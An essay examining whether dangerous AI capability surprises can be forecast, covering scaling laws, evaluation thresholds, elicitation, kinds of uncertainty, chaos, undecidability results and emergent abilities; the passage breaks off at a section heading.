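# Are some dangerous AI capability surprises unforecastable in principle?

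## What a capability forecast predicts and how it can miss

A capability forecast estimates when AI systems will be able to do a stated thing, or how likely they are to be able to do it by a stated date. The forecasts that matter most to governments and AI companies concern dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a weapon. Their recent record is poor. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most. Those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they did so only slightly.

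A capability surprise occurs when AI systems reach a dangerous level of ability at a time, or in a way, that forecasters thought unlikely. The open question is whether even the best possible forecaster would have missed some of these surprises.

### Training, loss and scaling laws

Most of these forecasts concern large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. They can also act on a computer when developers connect them to other software. A model starts as a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set at random. In pre-training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the model gives to the actual next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report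 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward the outputs they want. Nobody programs in an ability to add or to plan. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it afterwards, as a guide from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

The basic measure of training is loss, the model's average prediction error. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the n words that actually occurred, then

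L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that gave every correct word 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computing power ("compute") spent on training. In terms of compute alone, a common form is L(C) = E + a × C⁻ᵇ, where C is compute, a and b are constants fitted to past runs, and E is a floor that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. With b at 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%. The fit is often very good. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes dozens of data points across several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations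 from the curve. Developers can therefore estimate how much a large training run will reduce the loss before they pay for it, which gives them a reason to spend.

### Tests, thresholds and elicitation

People worry about what a model can do, rather than about a low loss in itself. Researchers measure what a model can do using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for grading the answers. A dangerous capability evaluation is a similar test for an ability that could cause serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes having such an ability from being inclined to use it. In practice, evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxies for the harmful tasks, and then try hard to get the model to succeed at them.

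A dangerous capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a company or government judges that a model poses serious risk. Google sets the "critical capability levels" in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) by identifying foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimal set of abilities it would need to do so. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that a single model could meet OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks, which depends on what the model can do, but not Google DeepMind's, which depends on the additional harm expected from it. The answer to when AI will be dangerous at hacking therefore depends on the threshold, so a forecast has to name the one it uses.

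Elicitation means bringing out what an already trained model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods: writing more careful prompts, giving the model tools such as a command line, picking the best of many attempts, and using software to guide the model through a task in stages. The gains can match those from five to twenty times more training compute. Any test score therefore depends on the elicitation effort, and a weak effort gives a score that is too low.

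### The chain from computing power to a date

A forecaster might want to predict when a model will first meet an invented threshold, such as "completes a 20-step laboratory planning task without help", that no model yet meets. The forecaster would use computing power to predict loss, loss to predict a test score, the score to predict a real hazard, and the hazard to predict a date.

The step from compute to loss is the most reliable. The forecaster trains a series of small models, or borrows results from someone who has, fits a curve and reads off the loss of the planned large one. But a scaling law is only an observed regularity, and it may break down at scales nobody has tried. A curve fitted to pre-training loss also leaves out the effects of post-training and of extra compute at the time of use, which lets a model work through a problem at length before it answers. The *International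 AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvement to these two factors, so a forecaster can predict the loss exactly and still misjudge what the model can do.

Predicting a test score from loss is much harder. The usual method, as *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes it, first uses the training budget to predict an intermediate quantity, such as the average log-probability of the correct answer, and then uses that quantity to predict accuracy on the benchmark. However, loss is an average over all the text, and very little of that text involves planning laboratory work. Ganguli and colleagues compare loss to seasonal averages, which can follow a steady course, and performance on a specific task to daily weather, which can depart from those averages.

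The 20 steps make forecasting harder still. If the task fails whenever one step fails, the chance of completing it is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for the phases of a cyberattack. Suppose for simplicity that every step has the same chance of success. At 80% per step, the model completes the whole task about 1% of the time; at 90%, 12%; at 95%, 36%; and at 99%, 82%. A forecaster who expected 95% per step when the true figure was 97% would be off by only two percentage points per step, but the completion rate would be 54% instead of 36%. And if the only models available for study succeed at 70% or 80% of steps, their scores on the full task will all be near zero, with no visible trend to extend.

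This link often fails in practice. The survey *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that in most cases test scores followed no predictable scaling law. Some scores fell as models grew, some showed no trend, and some rose suddenly. A law that held in one experimental set-up could also fail in another. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy followed a simple curve in compute under controlled conditions. Scores on a given test may therefore be predictable, but a forecaster has to check first, and a test on which every existing model scores zero provides little data for doing so.

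A forecaster who predicts a model's test score correctly can still misjudge the hazard, because someone has to carry out the plan the model writes. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. The models helped modestly but did not substantially increase the number who completed complex procedures. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much current models could help a novice, but it is good evidence that inferring hazard directly from a test score can be badly wrong.

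In that case the tests indicated more danger than laboratory work confirmed. The opposite error is also possible, and more worrying. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes that failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the skill that the proxy measures. A model that fails the 20-step plan might still help a user who supplies the missing steps, or might reach the same end by a route the evaluators never considered.

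The last link in the forecast is the date. Suppose the forecaster concludes that the threshold needs 1,000 times the "effective compute" of today's best model, meaning raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives growth of about fivefold a year for the compute in the largest training runs and twofold to sixfold a year for efficiency. Effective compute therefore grows tenfold to thirtyfold a year. At those rates the thousandfold increase takes from just over two years to three years, so uncertainty about efficiency alone moves the date by almost a year, even if every earlier link stays the same. Better elicitation can also move the date. At tenfold growth a year, a gain worth five to twenty times more training compute equals roughly eight to sixteen months of progress, and an evaluator may find it after the model is already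 in use. The date also depends on whether investors will pay for larger training runs. Leading runs cost around $500 million in compute, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

A forecaster can skip the intermediate steps in the chain and extrapolate past scores over time. Todd did something like this in March 2025, projecting what the trend would bring by the end of 2026 if it continued, and the numbers were too low.

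Even the date when AI crosses a capability threshold can be hard to establish. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI assistance doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company declared this threshold met in a filing of November 10, 2026, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A document dated one day earlier gives Anthropic's view, held with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading. But someone who had forecast the crossing for November 2026 would have trouble telling whether they were right.

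### Four arguments and a common reply

Most of these failures seem to come from gaps in knowledge that more work could fill, but some writers think part of the error would remain however much work was done, for four main reasons. First, some abilities, called emergent abilities, are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones, so tests of the smaller models may give no warning. Second, hazardous skills often combine several weaker ones, and the combination can start to work while each part is improving only slowly. Third, as *The Elicitation Game* observes, people keep finding new ways to draw skill out of a model after its release, so no test at release can establish what the model will eventually be able to do. Fourth, progress depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, and a forecaster could not describe those ideas in detail without already having them.

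The common reply is that better measurement removes the surprise. A test that gives credit for 14 correct steps out of 20 may show steady improvement where an all-or-nothing score shows none. The newest version of this reply is *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), which gave models varying amounts of help with each problem, such as the start of a worked solution. With help, even small models scored above zero, and accuracy rose smoothly as the help increased. The researchers fitted one curve to model size and amount of help together, then used it to predict how a large model would score with no help. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median forecast error fell from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

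That is a large improvement in the link from training to test scores, where forecasters have had so much trouble. It does not improve the links to hazard and date. The method also needs an existing test, usually with worked solutions. CSET raises a related doubt about the earlier smooth measures, because researchers devised them only after seeing the jumps. It adds that no one can predict an ability that no one has thought to measure.

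A good deal of safety policy depends on who is right. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to leave time to act after a warning, and it may test more often if progress shrinks that safety buffer. This works only if models take long enough to get from the alert threshold to the critical level. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in response to plans of this type that no method existed for predicting the size of the gap, or even whether there would be one. They concluded that developers who cannot justify such assumptions should halt.

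When a capability surprise comes without warning because forecasters lack knowledge, the remedy is research, including better tests, more careful elicitation, and forecasters with a track record. Such research cannot predict surprises that result from chance in the development process or from ideas that do not exist yet, so protection against them has to come from measures that work without a forecast. Several developers took such measures in 2025, when they strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models had already crossed a capability threshold.

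## What "unforecastable in principle" can mean

Engineers and statisticians have long distinguished epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a 50% probability in both cases. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about *kichwa*, which means head, but no reference book would remove the uncertainty about the toss.

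### Chance, missing knowledge and the information set

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more information could remove, and aleatoric uncertainty as the rest. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on engineering risk, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) argue that the distinction depends on the person building the model. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatoric if the modeller foresees no way. The label is therefore a judgement made at a particular time, and a better-equipped modeller may revise it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die roll. With enough microscopic information, a physicist could work out how the die will land, so the roll is random only relative to a coarser model that ignores this information.

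An extra input can have the same effect. Suppose half of all AI models of a certain size pass a test. A forecaster who knows only a model's size can do no better than 50%, so the result looks like chance. If the models that passed were all trained on more data than those that failed, a forecaster who also knows the amount of data can predict which models will pass. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the general case and conclude that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute. However, a forecasting model with more inputs needs more data to fit.

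Researchers disagree about what to call uncertainty that a better model would remove. For example, fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve makes the predictions too vague. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, one school uses "aleatoric" for all uncertainty that the chosen class of models cannot remove, including this vagueness. Another school rejects the label here because a curve would fit better. The dispute is partly verbal, but it matters when a forecaster calls the remaining error "irreducible" and means only that one kind of model cannot reduce it.

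A claim that a surprise was unforecastable should state what the forecaster could have known. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) argue that prediction error can be called irreducible only relative to an information set, which is everything available to the forecaster at the time of the forecast. They add that nobody can tell whether forecasters have already removed all the reducible error. Repeated failures to forecast something are some evidence of a limit, but they would also occur if every forecaster lacked the same input.

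More data may also be useless if it is the wrong data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a simple example. A hidden switch is equally likely to be on or off. A machine in room A shows the result of a fair coin toss, regardless of the switch, while a machine in room B shows the switch's position. A forecaster who has only visited room A has to predict what the machine in room B will show. A million more observations from room A would leave the forecast at 50%, but a single observation from room B would make it certain. The uncertainty is epistemic, since anyone who knows the switch's position has none, yet no amount of data from room A reduces it.

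Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: chance, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only data from a different source would remove. The example is extreme. If one observation in a thousand came from room B, the forecaster could learn the answer after roughly a thousand observations. A test on which every small AI model scores zero resembles room A, because testing more small models only adds zeros. The partial hints that van Adrichem and colleagues gave to small models worked because they provided a different source of data about the same ability.

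### Splitting up a forecast error

Once the information set is fixed, irreducible error has an exact meaning: it is the part of the error that remains after the best possible use of that information. Let Y be the number of months until an AI system crosses some threshold, and let m be the average of Y given everything in the information set. No forecast has a smaller expected squared error than m. A real forecaster does not know m and gives another number, F, which depends on the method and on the data the forecaster happened to collect. The expected squared error then splits as follows:

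E[(Y − F)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + (E[F] − m)² + E[(F − E[F])²]

Here E[(Y − m)²] is the irreducible variance, the spread of outcomes around the best possible forecast. The squared bias, (E[F] − m)², measures how far the forecaster's average forecast is from the best possible one. The estimation variance, E[(F − E[F])²], measures how much the forecasts would vary if the forecaster used other samples of data. There are no other terms if the luck that affects the outcome is independent of the luck that affected the forecaster's data. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) groups bias and estimation variance as "learning error", which depends on both the task and the forecaster's approach, while irreducible error depends only on the task.

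A hypothetical forecaster has a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 12 months, with a bias of 8 months and an estimation spread of 5. The irreducible variance is 144 − 64 − 25 = 55, and its square root is about 7.4 months. These components add as squares, so removing one reduces the typical error by less than that component's size. Removing the bias would cut the typical error from 12 months to 8.9, and removing only the estimation spread would cut it to 10.9.

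The 7.4-month figure depends on what the forecaster knows. If the forecaster could see the leading AI companies' confidential training schedules, and differences between those schedules accounted for 30 of the 55 units of variance, 25 units would remain, and the error would fall to 5 months (the square root of 25). AI development would be no more orderly, but the forecaster could remove part of the error that an outsider cannot.

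Real forecasting records are harder to split into bias and chance. A forecaster who predicts some thresholds too early and others too late may have an average error near zero, so the mistakes look like chance. Chance can also look like bias, because measuring bias takes many forecasts whose errors are at least partly independent, and forecasts about AI all share one history. If a single unexpected training method speeds everything up, twenty forecasts all turn out too slow, which looks like a shared bias but may be one piece of luck. Todd's finding that nearly everyone underestimated recent progress could reflect bias, chance or both.

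### Five meanings and five test cases

Even with the information set fixed, people call things unforecastable for very different reasons.

An outcome may be unforecastable because the laws of nature do not determine it, or because it is determined but depends on differences too small for anyone to measure. A computation may have no shortcut, so that the only way to learn its result is to run it. A question may belong to a family for which no single program can answer every question. The obstacle may also be logical, because knowing something early would amount to already having it. The philosopher Karl Popper based his argument against predicting future knowledge on an obstacle of this type. Finally, a forecast may be possible in principle but difficult in practice, because the information is secret or expensive, or the work would take too long.

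The table applies these meanings to five cases.

| Case | Physical chance | Sensitivity to detail | No shortcut, or undecidable | Logical bar | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a given atom decays | Yes | No | No | No | No: effort does not help |
| A die already rolled under a cup | No | No | No | No | Only until someone lifts the cup |
| A far digit of pi | No | No | Computable, but with a lot of work | No | Yes |
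| Weather on a given day next month | Perhaps a little | Yes | Needs a long simulation | No | Yes |
| Next year's training method | Perhaps | Perhaps | Nobody has shown it | Only for a full description | Yes |

The atom is the only clear case of chance in the strict sense. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, no earlier measurement would show when it will decay. But the total number of decays in a large sample can be forecast accurately. A physicist who expects a million decays from a lump of the same material in the next hour will usually be right to within about 0.1%, because the typical deviation is the square root of a million, or 1,000.

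Suppose a die has landed under a cup. A person who cannot see it should give each face a one-in-six probability, the same as before the roll, so we cannot tell from the probabilities alone whether the outcome is still a matter of chance or already settled but unknown.

A distant digit of pi doesn't depend on chance either, or on any measurement, but someone who has not calculated it should give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%. In base 16, a formula found in 1995 gives a chosen digit without calculating the ones before it, although the work still grows with the digit's position. People had not known of this shortcut before then, which is a reason for caution about inferring that no shortcut exists just because nobody has found one.

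Some of the training methods that AI companies will use next year probably already exist inside one of those companies, hidden from outsiders. Others may be methods that nobody has thought of yet. Nobody can fully describe such a method in advance, because doing so would mean inventing it, but that doesn't rule out estimating how much more efficient training will become.

### Chaos and the two-week limit on weather forecasts

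Weather is the best-studied example of sensitivity to detail. In the simplest form of chaos, a small error in the starting measurements doubles at a steady rate. Each tenfold improvement in measurement then extends the forecast by the same amount, about 3.3 doubling times, and in principle the forecast can be extended indefinitely. In the atmosphere, errors in small features such as individual clouds grow fastest and spread to larger ones. Each improvement therefore adds less time than the last, and however small the initial errors, they spoil the forecast within a fixed time. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect.

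The resulting limit is often put at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days, and then challenge it. Using GraphCast, an AI weather model, they took 732 starting times in 2020 and repeatedly adjusted the recorded starting conditions until the forecast matched what had actually happened. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average. In a smaller set of forecasts, run at higher numerical precision, some detectable skill lasted to 33 days, and skill at the level forecasters usually count as useful lasted to 27.5 days.

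Vonich and Hakim used the weather that later occurred to find these starting conditions. They showed that starting conditions exist from which GraphCast produces a good month-long forecast, but they leave open whether anyone could find them in time. Part of the adjustment also seems to have cancelled GraphCast's own errors, since the same starting conditions reduced errors in a different weather model by at most 21%.

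A more useful result for thinking about forecasts in general comes from *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI models on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow, large-scale variables and 256 fast, small-scale ones. Models that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them far better than models that saw everything. The models that saw everything reproduced the rapid growth of errors from the small scales, and their large-scale errors were about seven times greater. The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, a real weather model. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that moves forward one hour at a time.

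Leaving out detail in this way is called coarse-graining. It helps here because the AI model can learn the average influence of small features without tracking each one. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that the missing detail may be part of why AI weather models do poorly on unprecedented extremes, which are the events that matter most to a forecaster worried about dangerous surprises.

They cite an older estimate that forecasting weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. Current AI models do it with roughly 40 years. The estimate was for a forecaster who searches the records for a day almost identical to today and predicts that the same weather will follow. It may have been right for that method, but people could easily have read it as a limit on every method.

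### What Rice's theorem proves

Some writers believe that the theory of computation sets a firmer limit on what anyone can know about AI. They usually rely on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property.

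*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives an informal version of the proof. Suppose someone had a checker that could read any program and determine whether all its outputs would be acceptable. A programmer could then write a program that runs a copy of the checker on its own code, produces something unacceptable if the verdict is "acceptable", and produces only acceptable outputs if the verdict is "unacceptable". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

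Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure that gives the right answer for every program. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that it does not prevent anyone from settling the question for a particular program. A single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable in this sense, because one of two trivial programs, "print yes" and "print no", gives the correct answer, even if nobody knows which. Fox also argues that many traits people want in a machine depend on how it computes, and that Rice's theorem does not automatically cover those. This second point applies less to dangerous abilities, which mostly concern what a model does.

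For an AI model of fixed size, Melo and colleagues show that the question is decidable. Such a network always finishes its calculation, and its input is a fixed L bits long, so a tester could in theory try all 2ᴸ inputs. This is impossible in practice, because even 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, allow some 10³⁰¹ inputs. When developers run the model in a loop as an agent, it may also never finish, unless they limit the number of steps. Questions about capability thresholds generally include such a limit. For example, an evaluator can find out whether a given model completes a given simulated attack within ten hours by running it for ten hours.

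*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the strongest claim of this kind: no procedure can certify the safety of general AI reliably, completely and with a practical amount of computation. The paper extends the argument to finite machines with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no program can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. For systems that rewrite themselves, the paper argues that no general procedure can determine from today's certificate whether the system will still be safe after its next rewrite. But it concedes that the safety of one fixed, finite system at one moment is decidable, though the computation may be infeasible.

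These results matter to anyone who wants a proof covering all possible systems. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* concludes that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably, but the results do little to support this. The theorems show that a family of questions has no general solution, which doesn't establish how any individual system will behave.

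### Computations without shortcuts

Computational irreducibility is an idea from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is irreducible if the fastest way to learn its exact state after a million steps is to work through all million steps. Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and some produce patterns that look random.

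In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary cellular automata and succeeded with 240. Rule 146, for instance, produces seemingly random patterns. They grouped its cells in threes and recorded a 1 only where all three cells were 1. The coarser pattern follows rule 128, which soon settles down and is easy to predict. So a forecaster who can't predict each cell can still predict the coarser pattern exactly.

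The evidence is weaker than it looks. Only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, had been proved irreducible, and the predictable version of it that Israeli and Goldenfeld found is trivial because it tracks a short pattern that can occur at the start and never comes back. They have no proof that rule 146 is irreducible. They do show that a process can be irreducible in its details and still predictable at a coarser level, but some processes may have no useful coarse description.

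Training a large AI model may well be irreducible, since nobody knows how to obtain its final parameters without running the training. Scaling laws still predict its final loss, because loss is a coarse measure that ignores nearly everything about the individual parameters. Experiments are needed to find out whether predicting a dangerous ability is more like predicting the loss or more like predicting a single parameter, because the theory of computation does not answer this.

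### The fractal edge of trainable settings

An experiment on neural networks gives a more direct reason to doubt that training is predictable. Before training, a developer chooses settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. With poor choices, training diverges, meaning that the error grows without limit. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a tiny network many times with different values of two settings and mapped where training succeeded and where it diverged. In all six versions of the experiment, zooming in on the border between the two regions kept revealing new structure, over more than ten powers of ten in scale.

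A border's fractal dimension measures how intricate it is. A smooth line has dimension 1, and a border so tangled that it nearly fills the map has a dimension close to 2. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports that Sohl-Dickstein's values ranged from 1.17 to 1.98. If a developer knows the settings to within a distance ε, the share of the map where the outcome is uncertain is roughly proportional to ε²⁻ᴰ, where D is the dimension. With a smooth border, ten times more precision cuts the uncertain share by a factor of ten. The same improvement cuts the share by a factor of 2.8 at D = 1.55, and by less than 5% at D = 1.98.

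Near such a border, then, extra precision helps very little. This is an experimental finding, not a theorem about all networks. Sohl-Dickstein's networks had a single hidden layer of 16 units, fractal structure appeared only at the border, and some stretches of the border would not be fractal. The phenomenon probably isn't peculiar to those networks, since *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced it by adding simple ripples to the function that training minimises. It also matters in practice, because the best settings often lie close to the edge of instability. But the maps show whether training succeeds and how quickly, not which abilities a successfully trained model will have.

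### From exact answers to probabilities

A proof that exact answers are impossible doesn't rule out estimating probabilities. Suppose a developer picks 100 settings at random from a region where the border between runs that diverge and runs that don't is very tangled. If 30 of those runs diverge, the developer can forecast a 30% chance that the next random choice will too, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Similarly, no method can determine for every program whether it will ever crash, but a tester can run a random sample to estimate how many will crash within an hour. The proof of Rice's theorem relies on a program built to defeat the checker, and one such program among a thousand barely changes the estimate.

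A forecast is useful when its probabilities match how often events happen and differ from what an uninformed person would have said. Giving each possible value of a digit of pi a 10% chance is accurate but useless, because someone who knew nothing about pi would say the same.

Probabilities also help to separate irreducible error from capability surprise, because a crossing surprises only forecasters who thought it unlikely. Suppose the invented forecaster has removed all bias and estimation error, leaving only the irreducible error of 7.4 months, and the possible dates follow a bell curve. The forecaster should expect the threshold to fall more than 7.4 months early about one time in six, and more than 15 months early about one time in fifty. A crossing eight months early would be a large error in the date but not a great surprise. Frequent surprises are a sign that the stated probabilities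 were wrong, even if no one could have predicted the dates closely.

This reasoning depends on a random sample, and a future AI model is not a random draw from earlier models. It will be larger, and developers may train it in a new way. As in room A, the forecaster has plenty of data, but it comes from the wrong place. This is a much more serious obstacle to forecasting than undecidability.

### When nobody knows the odds

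In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for assigning odds. The radioactive atom is a case of pure risk. A forecaster faces Knightian uncertainty when they doubt the list of possible outcomes itself. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, someone can estimate a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but not if another person may secretly swap the coin, or if a toss may suddenly count as "invalid".

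*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls Knight's idea ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the variables, categories and models in an analysis are adequate. The standard checks do little to address it, because averaging over several models covers only the models someone wrote down, and checking probabilities against past frequencies requires choosing which past cases count as similar. Similarly, a company that forecasts when its AI models will reach five listed thresholds assigns no probability to a danger missing from the list.

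Many statisticians reply that a person can always name a probability. The company could set aside 10% for "something not on our list" and plan accordingly, which is better than setting aside nothing. But one careful forecaster might choose 2% and another 30%, and they may share no evidence that would settle the matter, although a count of past surprises could bring them closer. Knightian uncertainty is also not permanent. Once somebody names a danger and builds a test for it, the danger becomes an ordinary forecasting problem, though possibly a hard one.

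### Three questions for any claim of unforecastability

Whether an event is forecastable depends on what information the forecaster has. An event that outsiders could not have foreseen may have been obvious to an employee, or to anyone who had run one more experiment. Anyone who calls a surprise unforecastable in principle therefore has to specify whose knowledge they are assuming and which further data would not have helped. If they rule out only more data of the usual kind, data from another source may still make the event forecastable.

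Whether a surprise is forecastable can depend on the level of detail. A forecast might target the exact details of a new training method, the month in which a model passes a certain test, or the general pace of progress. An argument that the most detailed of these is unforecastable may not apply to the others. But a coarser forecast may not be useful. Even a perfect forecast of average ability is little help if the danger comes from one unusual skill.

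Whether something can be forecast may depend on how far ahead the forecast must reach. Meteorologists can forecast tomorrow's weather but mostly can't forecast the weather on a particular day next month, although the same physics governs both. For AI, the useful horizon depends on how long a response takes. If a company needs three months to strengthen its safeguards, a method that gives six months' warning is good enough, even if nobody can forecast two years ahead.

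## Sudden jumps with scale and the reply that the metric creates them

The argument from emergent abilities dates from 2022, when researchers pointed out that scores on individual tasks often did not improve as smoothly as loss fell. Ganguli and colleagues gave three-digit addition as an example. OpenAI's GPT-3 language models, released in 2020, got fewer than 1% of the sums right at every size below 6 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter one got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

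Such jumps can occur while loss falls smoothly, because loss averages over far more than any one task. Ganguli and colleagues chose harmless examples but warned that a harmful ability could appear in the same way after being absent from every smaller model.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition that most later work uses. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On a graph, the score stays close to chance up to some critical scale and then rises well above chance.

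One of their examples shows how a flat curve can mislead experts. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

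The critical scale also varies between families of models. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and Google's older LaMDA did not, although both were more than twice its size and had used more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as a possible reason. So a forecaster who knows the size at which one family gained an ability can't assume that the next family will gain it at the same size.

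### Breakthroughs on BIG-bench

Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Wei and colleagues sorted a slightly larger version, with 210 tasks, by how scores changed with model size. They listed 58 tasks on which scores rose smoothly and 67 that they called emergent. Of those 67, 25 emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. No model beat chance on another 45 tasks. The remaining 40 fit none of these groups, often because scores were unrelated to model size.

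Two of the researchers made these judgements by eye, since "near-random" has no exact definition. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jumped. Arithmetic, the best-known example, had a fairly low share of emergent tasks. The 45 flat tasks were the obvious candidates for the next jumps, but the type of task gave forecasters little guidance about which would jump first.

The BIG-bench team also devised a formula for how sudden an improvement is, which they called breakthroughness. Put the models in order of size, with scores y₁, y₂ and so on. Then

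breakthroughness = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²).

The sign is positive if the highest-scoring model is larger than the lowest-scoring one. The numerator is the total change in score, and the denominator is the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. Five invented models that score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 have a breakthroughness of 80/20 = 4. If they score 0, 0, 1, 8 and 80 instead, the squared steps are 0, 1, 49 and 5,184. Their median is 25, whose square root is 5, so the breakthroughness is 80/5 = 16.

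The result depends heavily on which model sizes were trained. An even rise gets a score of 4 with five models and 9 with ten. Gaps between sizes are also a problem for judgements by eye. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* extended the count beyond BIG-bench, and 44 of its 137 entries are MMLU subjects on which DeepMind's Chinchilla first succeeded at 70 billion parameters. The next smaller Chinchilla had 7 billion parameters and about one sixty-sixth of the training compute. With no model in between, nobody can tell whether these scores jumped or rose steadily.

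### The argument and its unstated premise

The argument for unforecastable jumps can be set out like this:

1. On some tasks, models score near chance over a wide range of sizes, and larger models then score far above chance.
2. The flat scores carry no information about where the rise will begin.
3. The smaller models provide no other information about the ability.

So nobody can forecast the jump by studying smaller models. In practice, Bowman (2023) wrote in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, a company that pays for a larger model is "buying a mystery box". It can count on getting valuable new abilities but can't say much about which ones.

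Premise 2 is plausible, since a row of zeros could be followed by a jump at the next model size, a jump at a hundred times that size, or no jump at all. Premise 3, which usually goes unstated, is that the forecaster has no information beyond the published score. But a researcher with access to a small model can also examine its wrong answers and the probabilities it assigned to the right ones.

### How a smooth trend turns into a cliff

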